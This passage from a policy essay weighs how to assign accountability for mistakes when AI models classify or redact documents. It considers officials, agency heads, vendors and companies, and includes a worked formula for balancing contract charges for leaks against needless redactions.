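Those who want a named official to be responsible can reply that this is a reason to give the official less to approve. An agency could limit the number of pages per day and let the official reject a whole batch or stop the tool. It could also track how often each official overrules the model. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and an official catches half of its mistakes, the official should overrule it about 100 times in 10,000 decisions. An official who has never overruled it is probably not reading the pages. These measures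 would slow the review, though speed was the reason for using the model.

An official could also sign for the system instead of each page. Classification guides already work similarly, since one official approves a guide and thousands of people apply it. A named official could approve a particular version of the model, with its instructions, cut-off and test results, and answer for the mistakes those choices made likely. If ACME eventually suggests classification levels across the Pentagon, somebody will have to make these choices anyway.

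The comparison with a guide is imperfect because a guide's author can read every entry before signing, but nobody can read a model's decisions about a million pages in advance. The signature would therefore provide about as much assurance as the tests behind it. It also couldn't replace the original classifier's personal judgment, which the order requires for something like the ferry paragraph.

### Agency heads and vendors

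Agency heads decide how many reviewers to hire, how much software to buy and how quickly the work must be done. If an analyst has one second per redaction, the agency head is more to blame for a wrong call than the analyst. Goitein and Shapiro proposed growing consequences for repeated bad audits, which would fall on managers and the agency as well as the individual classifier.

The best argument against holding agency heads liable is that they can't know about individual decisions and may have left office before an appeal exposes a mistake. Fear of blame could also make them more secretive. It would be fairer to hold them to duties they can perform themselves, such as paying for random samples, publishing the results and suspending a tool that fails. Then an agency head who never ordered a sample couldn't use ignorance of the tool's mistakes as an excuse.

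Only the vendor can fix some faults, such as a model's inability to work out distances from landmarks, because analysts can't retrain the model. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, which include reliability, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects those policies, which also include accountability, to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

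A vendor can reply that the agency chose the cut-off, supplied an out-of-date guide and won't let the company's engineers see the classified pages that the model got wrong. That is a strong defence if true, but a court could decide whether it is true only if the agency had kept the model's instructions and settings, which the vendor may have its own reasons for hiding. According to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study*, the researcher Ronald Capaldi wants agencies to audit the algorithms they use on requests and explain publicly how they use them. Capaldi also wants FOIA's trade-secret exemption clarified so that agencies can't use it to withhold contractors' AI procedures.

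Liability could also push vendors towards secrecy. A company that paid for every leak but nothing for needless redactions would do best by blacking out everything. The contract has to charge for both, and it has to allow for the fact that people discover leaks more often:

expected charge = chance of discovery × charge per discovered error.

Suppose an agency thinks a leak is 20 times as bad as a needless redaction, and people discover half of the leaks but only 1% of the needless redactions. If the charge for a discovered leak is *F* and the charge for a discovered needless redaction is *G*, the expected charges have the right ratio when

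0.50 × *F* = 20 × 0.01 × *G*, or *G* = 2.5 × *F*.

The vendor would have to pay two and a half times as much for a discovered needless redaction as for a discovered leak, even though the leak does 20 times as much harm. No agency is likely to sign such a contract. Auditing a larger random sample of the redactions would be easier to defend, because if auditors found 10% of the needless ones, the vendor would pay only a quarter as much for each one they found as for a discovered leak.

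### In a company

A company is freer to decide who answers for what. Employees owe it duties under their contracts, and it generally answers to outsiders for what they do at work. It can't easily blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

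The company may recover some of its losses from the vendor, depending on their contract, but software vendors usually limit what they will pay. When Copilot Chat summarised emails that customers had correctly labelled as confidential, Microsoft was at fault. If a law firm had lost a client's secrets that way, the client would still have complained to the law firm first.

Companies also have a better reason than agencies to care about false alarms. Outsiders generally have no right to a company's documents, so when its software blocks a harmless contract, the company itself loses the sale. Its managers can compare that loss with the damage a leak would do and adjust the software. This works less well when outsiders bear the harm, such as when a model marks a safety report confidential and the engineers who could have acted on it never see it.

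Defence contractors have less freedom to decide who is responsible. If the engineer who wrote the radar memo works for one, the company can't settle who answers for the lighthouse paragraph by contract alone, because the order's penalties apply to contractors as well as officials.
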